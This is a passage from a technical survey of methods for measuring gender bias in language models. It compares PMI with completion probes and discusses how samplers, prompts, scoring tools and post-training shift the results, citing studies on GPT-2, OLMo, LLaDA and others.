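Researchers also applied corpus statistics to model-written text before 2021. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, applied the same co-occurrence measure to a training corpus and to text from a small neural network trained on it. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) calculated PMI between a gender and the words that language models generate.

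### Two routes to the same number

The link between PMI and completion rates follows from the definition. Since p(job, woman) equals p(job | woman) × p(woman), the share of women cancels:

PMI(job, woman) = log [p(job | woman) / p(job)]

The same holds for men. Subtracting one from the other removes p(job) as well:

PMI(job, woman) − PMI(job, man) = log [p(job | woman) / p(job | man)]

The right-hand side contains only the two rates that a completion probe estimates. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues published this derivation in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (2021) and applied it to Wikipedia. For "nurse", the difference in PMI was 1.316, so the word was about 3.7 times as likely to appear near female terms as near male ones.

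The subtraction matters because a single PMI score depends on how many women the text mentions. In the table below, the invented job stays at 14% for women and 1% for men, and only the mix of sentences changes.

| Share of sentences about women | PMI(job, woman) | PMI(job, man) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | −2.01 | 2.64 |
| 20% | 1.36 | −1.28 | 2.64 |

The difference is always ln 14, because the job is 14 times as likely for women as for men (rounding makes the first row look off by 0.01). PMI(job, woman) more than doubles when women become scarcer, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Anyone who compares single PMI scores across two corpora could mistake a change in how often the texts mention women for a change in stereotyping.

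Such imbalances are normal. In the copy of English Wikipedia that Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues used for *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023), "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million. To see whether this affects bias scores, they shuffled all the words at random, which destroys every real association but keeps each word's frequency. Embedding-based scores still made frequent words look male. The difference in PMI did not clearly depend on frequency, although it leaned slightly towards male throughout.

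PMI also did about as well as embeddings at recovering who holds which job. In the 2021 paper, Valentini and colleagues compared bias scores from Wikipedia with women's share of US occupations. The correlation was 0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for each of two embedding methods. It rose to 0.79 for PMI when they gave less weight to jobs with few mentions. (PMI needs seed words as well, and they took theirs from Caliskan and colleagues' lists.)

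Because the two routes lead to the same ratio, tools made for PMI also work on completions. Valentini and colleagues give an approximate margin of error for the difference, which for uncommon words is

1.96 × √(1 / mentions with women + 1 / mentions with men)

With 140 and 10 mentions, the margin is 0.64. The job could therefore be about 7 to 27 times as likely for women, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the ten mentions with men. With 7,000 completions per gender, as in the GPT-2 study, the range would shrink to between 11 and 18.

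The log ratio is undefined when a job never appears for one gender. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the counts, but the result then depends heavily on the constant. Suppose a job appears five times for women and never for men, in samples of equal size. Adding 0.01 to each count, as Valentini and colleagues did in 2023, gives a log ratio of 6.2, while adding 0.5 gives 2.4. Kirk and colleagues' table of counts avoids the problem because it shows a zero.

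The table also gives the rates, which cannot be recovered from the ratio alone. The finding that GPT-2 gave women a narrower range of jobs depends on those rates, so a list of PMI differences could not have shown it.

### What the researcher controls

A completion probe has an advantage over found text because it is an experiment. The researcher puts "woman" in half the prompts and "man" in the other half and keeps everything else the same, so any difference beyond chance in the jobs the model names must come from that word.

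In found text, the writers decide when to mention women and in what setting. If Wikipedia has more articles about men's football than women's, "goalkeeper" will have a high PMI with male terms because of what the site covers. Counting nearby words is also a poor measure of who has the job. Valentini and colleagues counted words within a ten-word window, so "The nurse gave him his coat" adds to the link between "nurse" and men. In completions of "The woman works as a", the job nearly always belongs to the woman.

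The experiment also partly addresses the worry about templates. Suppose "works as a" doubles the rate of the invented job for everyone, from 14% to 28% for women and from 1% to 2% for men. The ratio is still 14, so the template's effect cancels. If the wording doubles the rate only for women, the ratio becomes 28, and a researcher using a single template cannot distinguish the effect of the wording from a stronger association in the model.

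The template's effect doesn't cancel out when a researcher compares completions with an outside standard. Kirk and colleagues, for example, compared the share of women's top five jobs in GPT-2's output with the share in the US workforce. GPT-2's figure includes any effect of the template and the US figure doesn't, so the comparison has the same confound that Kirk and colleagues attribute to PMI.

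### Models take over the crowdworkers' task

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral a third of the captions from SNLI's training set and nearly the same instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. Each model produced about 134,000 training pairs. They also tried Google's PaLM 2 but dropped its sentences because too many didn't fit the instructions. The models' sentences shared few words with the originals, so the models weren't just reproducing memorized SNLI sentences.

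The PMI lists again followed gender stereotypes, although few of the words were jobs. In GPT-4's sentences, the words most closely linked to "woman" included "oven", "baking" and "bikini", and those for "man" included "mowing", "suit" and "tuxedo". When the caption mentioned men, all three models tended to write about workers, and some lists included soldiers, cowboys or fishermen. Apparent exceptions, such as "scientist" for "woman" in Llama's and Mistral's definitely true sentences, did not pass the significance test.

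The instruction to write something definitely false could reverse a stereotype. For captions that mentioned women, GPT-4's top five words included "suits", "meeting" and "business". For captions about a man, they included "bikini". GPT-4 probably made the sentences about women false by swapping the women for men or by moving them to a setting it associated less with women, so the first list is not good evidence that it associates women with business.

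The prompt also left more literal traces. Llama used the word "Someone" 4,092 times, always in possibly true sentences, and the prompt's example of a possibly true sentence contained that word. GPT-4 repeated stock phrases and described people as "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. So Kirk and colleagues are right that generation can contaminate a corpus. Completion probes carry the same risk because they also use prompts.

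Proebsting and Poliak note that they tried only one prompt, and small changes in wording can alter a model's answers a great deal. Still, people and models worked from almost the same instructions, so the study can compare them with each other. For example, the models mentioned race much less often than the crowdworkers did, a difference that is hard to attribute to the prompt. The stereotypes that people and models share are harder to explain, because they could come from the writers, the captions or the instructions.

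### Tracing a bias to the training text

A completion probe can show that a model links nurses with women, but not where the link came from. To find the source, a researcher has to examine the training text, which necessarily exists before the measurement. For this question, a pre-generated corpus is what the researcher wants to study.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, did this with OLMo 7B, a forerunner of OLMo 3. Its developers published both the model and Dolma, the corpus of about three trillion tokens that its training text came from. For each of 220 jobs, they sampled 100,000 documents that mentioned the job and looked for gendered words in the same sentence. They used plain shares instead of PMI. Only 28 of the jobs occurred more often with female words than with male ones. The most female was "homemaker", at 85%.

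They then tested the base model and two post-trained versions. They wrote 23 prompts with a slot for the job, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...", and sampled 50 responses for each job, prompt and sampler setting. With four settings and three models, that made over three million responses. They kept the responses that used words for only one gender and calculated women's share for each job.

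The table shows how far, on average, the jobs were from an even split. A score of 0.25 corresponds to a typical split of 75 to 25.

| Text | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 |
| OLMo 7B, base model | 0.35 |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 0.21 |
| After further training on preferred answers | 0.25 |

The base model's gender shares correlated strongly with Dolma's but were more lopsided, mostly because women appeared even less often. In architecture and engineering, for example, women's share was seven percentage points lower than in Dolma. The final model had the same score as Dolma but skewed in the opposite direction, making most jobs predominantly female. In architecture and engineering, women's share was 51 points higher than in Dolma. The jobs still kept some of their stereotyped order, with women's share rising least in manual work.

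Thaler and colleagues conclude that the base model amplifies the bias in its training text. Part of the difference in bias between the responses and the training text may come from how they counted. In the responses, the prompt made the worker the subject of the sentence, and the researchers discarded any text that mentioned both genders. In Dolma, a gendered word could refer to anyone in the sentence. For example, a plumber's female customer would be counted as a female plumber, which makes a male-dominated job look more balanced than it is.

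The choice of prompt and sampler explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share, which the researchers take as a sign that their results are robust. But women's share varies so much between jobs, from carpenters to homemakers, that even a moderate effect of wording would explain only a small percentage of the total variation.

The training text explains less about the post-trained versions. In the fine-tuning examples, 61% of gendered words near jobs were still male. That is more balanced than Dolma, and Thaler and colleagues suggest it may explain the rise in women's share, but it cannot easily explain why a model would go past parity. The preference data may explain this better, because the answers the model learned to favour had a smaller gender imbalance (12.8%) than those it learned to avoid (20.4%), and that contrast may have pushed it towards women. In the OLMo 3 study, Gadhia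 and colleagues found that word counts in the fine-tuning data could not account for a similar shift.

Other corpus audits examine text without prompting a model. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds mentions of social groups in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and rates how favourably the text presents them. A developer could run such a check before training.

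Outsiders can trace a bias this way only if the developer publishes the training text, and even then a strong correlation doesn't prove a cause. The gender associations for nurses in Dolma and OLMo might match because of the sentences that mention nurses, or because the model picked up broader ideas about gender and care from the rest of the text. To find out which, someone would have to change the sentences and retrain the model, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did with much smaller embeddings. This would be expensive for OLMo 7B, which was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens.

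## How prompts, samplers and scoring tools change a completion result

Anyone who repeats a completion probe will get a slightly different count, because the sampler draws at random. If a model's true rate for a job is p, the rate measured from n independent completions has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error for a true rate of 14% is 3.5 percentage points with 100 completions and 0.4 points with 7,000, the number Kirk and colleagues drew for each of their main prompts. Halving the error takes four times as many completions. Relative to the rate, the error is largest for rare jobs. With 100 completions, a job with a true rate of 1% has a standard error of one point, as large as the rate itself.

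The formula applies only to repeated runs with the same prompt, sampler and scoring tool. Changing any of these can move the result by far more than 0.4 points, and drawing more completions does not reduce that shift.

### What the sampler does to a 60/40 split

Suppose a model gives one job a probability of 60% and another 40%, and each job title is a single token. At a temperature of 0.5, the first job's probability becomes 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%.

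| Sampler | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 55% | 45% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Greedy decoding (always the most probable token) | 100% | 0% |

Top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens instead. In the running example, if more probable jobs already account for 90% of the answers for men, a top-p of 0.9 removes the invented job, which makes up 1% of their answers. Its share among women rises from 14% to about 16%. The job then appears only in answers for women, although the model's unfiltered ratio is 14 to 1.

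In the extreme case, Kirk and colleagues' own check with top-k set to 1, GPT-2 produced a single job per gender. Two other early studies tested how much such settings affect bias scores, but they rated how favourably completions portray a group rather than counting jobs, and their models are now of historical interest.

Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, prompted GPT-2 and the similar model GPT-Neo with phrases such as "The man worked as" and drew 100 completions of each prompt at every setting. When only top-k changed, from 10 to 2,000, the share of GPT-2's completions with negative regard ranged from 16.5% to 36.8% for Asian people and from 17.4% to 36.3% for Christians. In GPT-2's completions, the better-treated group also switched from Christians to Muslims at a top-p of about 0.65.

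The gap between groups can shrink even as the portrayal of both gets worse. When Dhamala and colleagues raised the temperature, negative regard in GPT-2's completions rose from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men. The increase was larger for women, so the gap fell from 11 points to about 5.

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, measured bias by dividing the average score of the completions about one group by the average for another. With ten new tokens and a temperature of 1, GPT-2's completions were slightly more toxic for women than for men (a ratio of 1.07). At a temperature of 0.6, the ratio fell below 1, reversing the direction of the bias. Greedy decoding gave much higher ratios than the other settings, but it yields only one completion per prompt, so a few toxic sentences can dominate the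 average.

Later tests of temperature disagree, but two fit the arithmetic above. *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of how models link places with gender, found that a low temperature turned a near-tie between "man" and "woman" into a clear lead in one model, though temperature had little effect on most of the others. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B's pronouns followed cultural stereotypes less closely at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0.3, at least when the context contained no earlier pronoun.

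*Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers Nepali stereotypes, reports that average agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature increased from 0 to 1. *DIF* (2025) found substantial noise and no clear pattern, but it used the most common of three sampled answers, which by itself turns a 60/40 split between two options into 65/35.

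Researchers also choose different sampling settings. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9, on the grounds that greedy decoding could hide real variation in the answers. Gadhia and colleagues sampled at four temperatures from 0.2 to 1. A 60/40 split at temperature 1 would become 64/36 at 0.7 and 88/12 at 0.2, so percentages from two studies are hard to compare unless both give their settings.

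### Reading the probabilities directly

For a one-word answer, researchers can read the word's probability directly from the model, which removes both the chance error and the effect of the sampler settings. At temperature 1 without top-k or top-p, the share of sampled completions that give the word approaches this probability as the sample grows. However, companies often restrict access to the probabilities.

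Calculating the probability of an answer directly from the model becomes hard when the answer is longer than a word. The probability of "security guard" is the probability of "security" times that of "guard" after "security". A researcher who wants the model's total rate for the job also has to add the probabilities of "night security guard", "guard at a bank" and every other phrase that means the same thing. With sampling, the researcher doesn't have to list these phrases in advance and only has to recognise the ones that appear.

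*Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) combines the two methods by sampling many continuations, merging them into a tree and showing the probabilities along its branches. In one test, the base model Apertus-8B continued "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a". The word "professional" leaned towards men's names by 69% to 31%. That word is not a job, but its branch continued to "soccer player" and "musician", which the next-token probabilities alone would not have shown.

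*Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two methods agree on misgendering, where a model uses the wrong pronoun for someone whose pronouns the text has already made clear. The study converted three existing datasets so that each worked with both methods. In the probability version, a sentence had a gap, and the test picked the pronoun that made the whole sentence most probable. In the generation version, the model continued the text, and the test took the first pronoun the model wrote. Across six open models, the two versions gave different verdicts on 20.2% of cases.

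Much of this disagreement may come from comparing a winner with a single draw. If a model gives "she" 60% and "he" 40%, the probability test always returns "she", while a random continuation says "he" four times in ten. The verdicts then differ 40% of the time although both tests use the same probabilities. Subramonian and colleagues derive this in an appendix. For a pronoun that comes next in the text, the chance of disagreement is

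1 − (probability of the test's chosen pronoun / total probability of all the candidate pronouns)

A study that compared the 60% with the share of "she" in a large sample would not have this problem.

The other cause the researchers identify is more serious for research on bias. The probability test also scores the words after the gap, so it can give an exact probability for a sentence the model would hardly ever produce. When the test sentences came from fixed templates, verdicts from the two versions were almost uncorrelated for most pronouns in two of the datasets' main comparisons. When the researchers built the sentences from the models' own continuations, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

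### A sampler that reversed the answer

Reading probabilities also helps show what a sampler adds. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) did this for diffusion language models. GPT-2 and most chatbots generate one token after another, whereas a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Its sampler therefore determines where the next tokens go as well as what they are.

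When a diffusion model called LLaDA wrote short stories about a manager, it put 66% of its probability on the manager being female, but only 21% of the stories had a female manager.

They calculated the 66% from the model's probabilities for a fully blank page. They found the blank where a gendered pronoun was most likely and took the probability of female pronouns there as a share of the total for female and male pronouns. To check this method, they generated 120 stories for each of 60 occupations with a slow procedure that should sample faithfully from the model's distribution. The occupations ranked in nearly the same order under both methods (rank correlation 0.97), and the blank-page method took one pass through the model per occupation instead of 11,520.

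They then tested LLaDA's default sampler on the same 60 occupations, fitting the equation

log odds of a woman in the stories = α + β × log odds of a woman in the model's probabilities

If the stories follow the model's probabilities, α is 0 and the slope, β, is 1. The default sampler gave a slope of 1.80, which exaggerates any lean the model already has. With α at 0, that slope would turn a 60% share into 67%.

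A steep slope cannot explain the result for managers, however, because it would push 66% further up. The stories also shifted towards men overall (α was −0.79), but even with both effects, the fitted equation predicts that about 60% of the managers would be women. The 21% is an extreme case, and the slope better summarises the 60 occupations.

Che and colleagues trace the distortion to two features of the sampler. At each step, LLaDA's default rule draws a token for every blank, keeps the draws with the highest probabilities and discards the rest. If "He" was more probable than "She" in a given position, a drawn "She" is therefore less likely to be kept than a drawn "He". In one recorded step, a blank where "She" was drawn ranked 25th of 28 in the order for keeping tokens. It ranked third under a rule that ignores which token was drawn. Che and colleagues estimate that the default rule multiplies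 the odds of the more probable gender by about 2.3, which is enough to reduce the other gender's probability from 40% to 22%.

The second feature is the order in which the sampler fills the blanks. It writes the most certain answers first, and the words it writes before the first pronoun tend to make a male pronoun more likely. To test this, the researchers began stories in order of certainty or in random order, stopped them just before the first gendered word, and then finished them all in random order. For prompts where the model's own probabilities were close to even, men were the protagonists in 69% of the stories begun in order of certainty and 49% of those begun in random order. With the default rule, writing faster raised the male share for such prompts from 55% at one token per step to 80% at four.

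The slope of 1.80 still overstates the effect of these features, because the main experiment used a temperature of 0.5, which steepens the slope by itself. The researchers' temperature tests, run without top-p, help separate the two effects.

| Rule for choosing which blanks to fill | Slope at temperature 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (depends on the drawn tokens) | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.78 | 1.73 |
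| Most certain blanks first, whatever the draw | 1.81 | 1.44 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| Random order | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.18 | 0.77 |

At 0.5, most of the excess over 1 would remain if the rule ignored the drawn tokens. At 1.0, nearly all the exaggeration comes from the default rule. That comparison is less reliable, though, because the second rule's text broke down, and 87% of its English stories contained Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

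The researchers removed most of the distortion by first drawing the pronoun from the model's own probabilities, then using the sampler to generate the story around it. This lowered the slope to 1.04.

The flaw is specific to diffusion models. Qwen2.5-7B writes from left to right, so sampling at a temperature of 1 draws exactly from its probabilities. It wrote 78.6% of its stories about women at that temperature and 81.7% under greedy decoding. This small change in the total could still hide larger changes for individual occupations, because a low temperature raises the share of women in mostly female jobs and lowers it in mostly male ones.

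### The prompt

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, which compares GPT-4, GPT-4o, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, shows that the prompt can have a large effect on the result. Döll, Döhring and Müller wrote 20 sentences that could fit any of 45 occupations, such as "The cashier received compliments for her friendly demeanor". The models filled in a missing pronoun, chose the likelier of two versions of the sentence, or supplied the next word after "for". In a fourth task, the models listed ten first names for someone in the job.

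For each model and task, the researchers fitted a straight line relating women's share in the answers to women's share of each job's US workforce. The table gives the value of each line for a job in which half the workers are women.

| Model | Fill the gap | Choose a sentence | Complete the sentence | List names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20% | 77% | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 85% | 40% | 37% |
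| PaLM 2 | 40% | 76% | 43% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 29% | 70% | 35% | 46% |

Each model's results differ by 36 to 57 points across tasks, compared with 9 to 19 points between models on the same task. The variation across tasks comes mostly from the task of choosing between two sentences, and without it the range is 4 to 25 points. A researcher could report that GPT-4 favours men or that it favours women, depending on the task.

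The 100 answers per occupation in each sentence task also provide less evidence than 100 independent answers would. The researchers ran each of the 20 sentences five times at a temperature near zero, changing only the order of the options, so the repeats were far from independent.

These models are old, and the four tasks use different questions. A stricter test keeps the question the same and changes only its wording. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) applied such a test to eight more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It asked each model whether it agreed with 200 stereotypes about gender, ethnicity, age and other traits, using five equivalent wordings at a temperature of zero. For 17.1% of the 1,600 pairs of model and statement, the answer changed at least once.

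Part of that variation is ordinary instability. When the researchers sent the same prompt three times at a temperature of zero, 6.3% of the answers still changed. With three different wordings, 10.5% changed. Rewording the question therefore added only about four points, and it left the ranking of the models mostly intact. Changing the format of the task affected the ranking more. Across four formats, 9 of the 28 possible pairs of models swapped places.

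Gan and colleagues also tested how best to allocate a fixed number of responses. They took the average over 360 templates as the reference and simulated smaller studies with 200 responses per model. Studies that used a single template missed the reference by 10.6 points on average, while those that spread the 200 responses at random over all the templates missed it by 1.9. The single-template studies also put 20.6% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4.8% for the others. The templates varied in tone, assigned role and task as well as in wording, so rephrasing alone would cause an error smaller than 10.6 points. Still, the result counts against a design like the GPT-2 study's, in which thousands of completions of one sentence give a very precise estimate, but only for that sentence.

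Some prompt changes that look minor alter the question. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) recorded which pronouns six open models linked to physical traits, such as long hair or a moustache. They added an instruction to some prompts and mentioned gender in others, for example by replacing "the word that immediately comes to mind" with "the gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind". These changes shifted most models' mix of pronouns by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). "They" became more common and "he" less common. Similar edits to two published bias tests shifted the results and sometimes reversed them.

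This result shows that a test can change a model's answers by naming the subject of the test. It isn't evidence that the models answer the same question erratically, because asking for a pronoun is a different request from asking for a word. The shifts were larger in the generated answers than in the probabilities, as expected when a sampler favours the leading option. A move from 55/45 to 45/55 changes each probability by only ten points, but it flips every answer under greedy decoding.

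Marcuzzi and colleagues found that the contrast between questions about one person and forced choices between two was even greater when the models reasoned step by step before deciding who should get some advantage. Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no gender gap when the prompt mentioned one candidate at a time, but when it had to choose between a man and a woman, it chose the woman about 88% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning made the models' choices between groups more stable across rewordings but also more biased, so stability doesn't necessarily indicate low bias.

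The choice of prompt set can also change the result. Akyürek and colleagues compared BOLD, which consists of sentence openings from Wikipedia, with a set of simple templates such as "The woman is the most". When GPT-2 generated ten new tokens, its toxicity ratio of women to men was 1.07 with BOLD and 1.27 with the templates. At 50 tokens, BOLD gave the higher ratio, 1.43 compared with 1.23.

Text length had a bigger effect on comparisons between religions. The ratio for Sikhism against Hinduism fell from 18 with 10 tokens to 3.8 with 40. Ratios this large usually mean the average in the denominator is close to zero, so a handful of sentences can change the result.

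### Scoring the completions

The tool used to score completions can change which gender the result favours. Akyürek and colleagues ran two automatic sentiment tools on GPT-2's completions. One gave a ratio of 1.03, in favour of women, and the other gave 0.94, in favour of men. The paper gives no margins of error for these ratios. The model it names as the second tool was trained to answer questions, not to rate sentiment, so either the paper names the wrong model or the tool was a poor choice.

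Their results for GPT-3 are harder to dismiss. For one batch of short completions, a toxicity tool called Detoxify put the ratio of women to men at 1.83, and Google's Perspective API put it at 0.85. The tools' scores also didn't depend on whom a sentence insulted. One completion got a toxicity score of 0.98 because it described a bride as the victim of a rape.

Kirk and colleagues' method has the advantage of avoiding these tools, because it counts jobs. It still needs software to find the job titles, and that software can miss some. If the prompt names the job and the researcher counts genders instead, the researcher needs a way to determine the gender of the person in the text.

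Gadhia and colleagues found that 15.9% of their stories were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns, so they used a language model to classify gender instead of relying on pronouns. They checked the classifier on stories whose prompts had stated the gender. It gave the same gender as the prompt for 90.5% of these stories, the opposite gender for 5.5% and no gender for the remaining 4%.

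Errors of that size make jobs look more balanced than they are. If the classifier errs equally often for both genders, a job whose stories are 95% about women will appear to be 90% female. The classifier's true error rate may be lower, since some of the mismatches could be stories in which the writing model did not follow the prompt.

The labeling method can also determine whether a result is statistically significant. Che and colleagues had two people label 300 stories and a third settle their disagreements. On a representative 200 of these, a language model judge was right 98.5% of the time and pronoun counting 91%. Most of the pronoun-counting errors were on stories with more than one character. With the judge's labels, LLaDA's default rule had a slope 0.28 higher than the rule that ignores the drawn token, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.51. With the pronoun counts, the difference was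 0.15, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.38, which includes zero.

Subramonian and colleagues had similar trouble when they scored continuations automatically by the first pronoun. That pronoun sometimes referred to another person or to a thing, and the method missed mistakes later in the text. Two people who labelled the same continuations agreed 96% of the time, and the automatic method fell short of that for many models.

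### What a study should report

To reproduce a completion result, other researchers need the exact prompts, the model version, the number of completions per prompt, their length, and the temperature, top-k and top-p. For diffusion models, Che and colleagues recommend also reporting the rule for choosing which blanks to fill and the number of tokens written per step. They also recommend reporting the model's own probabilities separately from the sampler's effect, which is possible for any model whose probabilities researchers can read.

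A study that reports only one setting, even in full, can't show whether another would have given the opposite result. Akyürek and colleagues propose a table with a row for each combination of prompt set and sampler setting and a column for each scoring tool, plus human ratings of a subsample. Gao and Kreiss ask for varied prompts and for the range of results across them. For job counts, the columns could be different ways of extracting and merging job titles. The study should also report the share of completions it discarded and the error rate of its labels.

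The margin of error should account for variation between prompts as well as the number of completions. Suppose a researcher splits 7,000 completions evenly among ten templates, and the rate for a job averages 14% but varies between templates with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the templates are a fair sample of the possible wordings, the standard error is 5 / √10, or about 1.6 points. That is about four times the 0.4 points that the same number of completions would give if they all came from one template.

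## Whether completion probes predict bias in ordinary use

Careful reporting makes a completion result repeatable, but it doesn't show that it holds for any other use of the model. Kirk and colleagues tried to address this with their first premise, that completions are a generative model's most natural form of output.

The premise held for GPT-2, which can only continue text. Most people now give instructions to post-trained models, asking for a story, a job advertisement or a ranking of applicants. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to finish "The woman works as a". The premise still supports examining generated text, but it now supports examining continuations of a five-word fragment only if the results carry over to the things people ask for. Whether they do is a question of what Jacobs and Wallach call predictive validity.

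### Short tests against longer tasks

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) examines this question in seven instruction-tuned models by comparing short, artificial tests of gender and jobs with three longer writing tasks. The figures below come from the 2025 revision, which adds GPT-4 and Mixtral to some of the comparisons.

The short test prompts the model with a job title and the word "is", as in "accountant is". The researchers add up the probabilities that the next word is one of 11 male words, such as "he", "his" or "boy", do the same for 11 female words, and scale the two totals to sum to one. This is close to a completion probe in which the prompt names the job and the model supplies the gender.

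For the longer tasks, the models wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a user persona (a short profile of an imaginary customer, used in product design), and a simple paragraph for people learning English. The researchers took 40 jobs from WinoBias, half of them held mostly by women, and collected 30 or 64 texts per job for each task. They classified a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male.

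They calculated three scores for each model, where p(male) and p(female) are the shares for one job:

- neutrality = average of |p(male) − p(female)|
- skew = average of p(male) − p(female)
- stereotype = average of p(the job's majority gender) − p(the other gender)

Suppose a model makes 90% of nurses women and 90% of mechanics men. Its neutrality score is 0.8, its skew is 0 and its stereotype score is 0.8. A second model that makes 90% of both nurses and mechanics women also scores 0.8 on neutrality, but its skew is −0.8 and its stereotype score is 0.

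If the short test is a good guide to bias in the longer tasks, both should rank the models in roughly the same order. The table gives the rank correlations for the seven models that could be tested both ways.

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

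The average is 0.12. Lum and colleagues also examined using the short test to choose a model. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on the short test. The longer tasks gave the same result in three of nine comparisons, which is the rate expected from random guessing. Among all seven models, the least biased one on the short test was never the least biased on the longer tasks, though chance alone would produce this about a quarter of the time.

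Seven models are too few to show that there is no relationship. With seven, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and a study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The seven also come from only two families, Llama 2 and Google's Flan-PaLM. Lum and colleagues' check of individual jobs is more telling. In the Llama 2 models, the jobs that the short test linked to women were not reliably the ones given to women in the longer texts.

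Two features of the scoring also make the comparison harder to interpret. For skew, the researchers counted the lowest score as the least biased even when it was negative, so a model that wrote only about women would rank as the least biased. The neutrality score never falls to zero in a finite sample, because it counts chance imbalances in both directions. A perfectly balanced model would score about 0.15 with 30 texts per job and 0.10 with 64.

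The result also may not carry over to Kirk and colleagues' method. "Accountant is" would usually continue with a word such as "a" or "responsible", and "accountant is his" is barely English. If the 22 listed words have a tiny combined probability, scaling them up magnifies differences between sentences that the model would almost never write. "The woman works as a" is more naturally followed by an occupation, which is what the researcher counts. Lum and colleagues didn't test that kind of prompt, so their study doesn't show whether it would have done better.

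Their other comparison, between the longer tasks themselves, is harder to explain away. Across the nine models, the rank correlation, averaged over the three scores, was only 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. So the more realistic prompts didn't produce a general measure of bias either. Bias in a particular use, such as bedtime stories, has to be tested in that use.

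When Lum and colleagues tried ten wordings of each prompt on the Llama 2 models, scores varied less within each of the longer, more realistic tasks than on the short test, which is one advantage of the longer tasks. But they wrote the longer prompts themselves instead of taking them from real conversations, and they state that nobody has validated the tasks for realism.

### What post-training changed

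Post-training also changes the bias itself. Gadhia and colleagues tracked this change in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, collecting 19,200 stories across 15 jobs, two levels of education and four temperatures. Half the stories came from prompts that stated the worker's gender, and half from prompts that left it unspecified.

When the model chose a gender, each stage of training raised the odds that it chose a woman, relative to the base model. The last column shows the percentage of women each odds ratio would give for a job where the base model chooses a woman half the time.

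| Stage of training | Odds ratio | 95% interval | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| Training on preferred answers | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

Most of the shift appears at the first stage, but the prompt also changes there, from the opening of a story to an instruction to write one. The figure of 2.31 therefore combines the effects of training and the prompt change.

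The three post-trained versions shared a prompt, and the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36 from the first to the last. The intervals overlap heavily, so there is only weak evidence that the later stages added anything. Also testing the post-trained versions with the base model's prompt would help separate the effect of the prompt from that of post-training.

The fine-tuning data don't offer a simple explanation. Female words such as "she" and "mother" outnumber male ones by 7.7%, an odds ratio of 1.08, but the data mostly associate the 15 jobs with men. Neither pattern, if copied, would produce an odds ratio of 2.31.

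The differences between jobs remained far larger than the effect of training. Compared with an artist, a secretary had 8.21 times the odds of being a woman and a carpenter 0.006 times, so the odds for the two jobs differ by a factor of about 1,400. The regression used to estimate these odds assumes that training multiplies them equally for every job, so it can't show by itself that the order of the jobs survived. The results for individual jobs support that conclusion, because mostly male jobs remained the least likely to go to a woman.

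The other half of the stories is more relevant to Kirk and colleagues' template because the prompt stated the gender. In the base model, stories about women were 0.23 standard deviations more varied in content than stories about men. After post-training, they were about half a standard deviation less varied. The final model showed no such gap in stories where it supplied the gender. The word "woman" in a prompt can apparently change how a model writes, so results from a probe that always names the group may not apply to stories in which the model supplies it.

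### More women in the same order

Training can raise the overall share of women in the results and still leave occupational stereotypes in place, because stereotypes are differences in that share between jobs. The table shows how the share changes for three invented jobs when training multiplies the odds of a woman by 3.14.

| Job | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 5% | 14% |
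| Doctor | 40% | 68% |
| Nurse | 90% | 97% |

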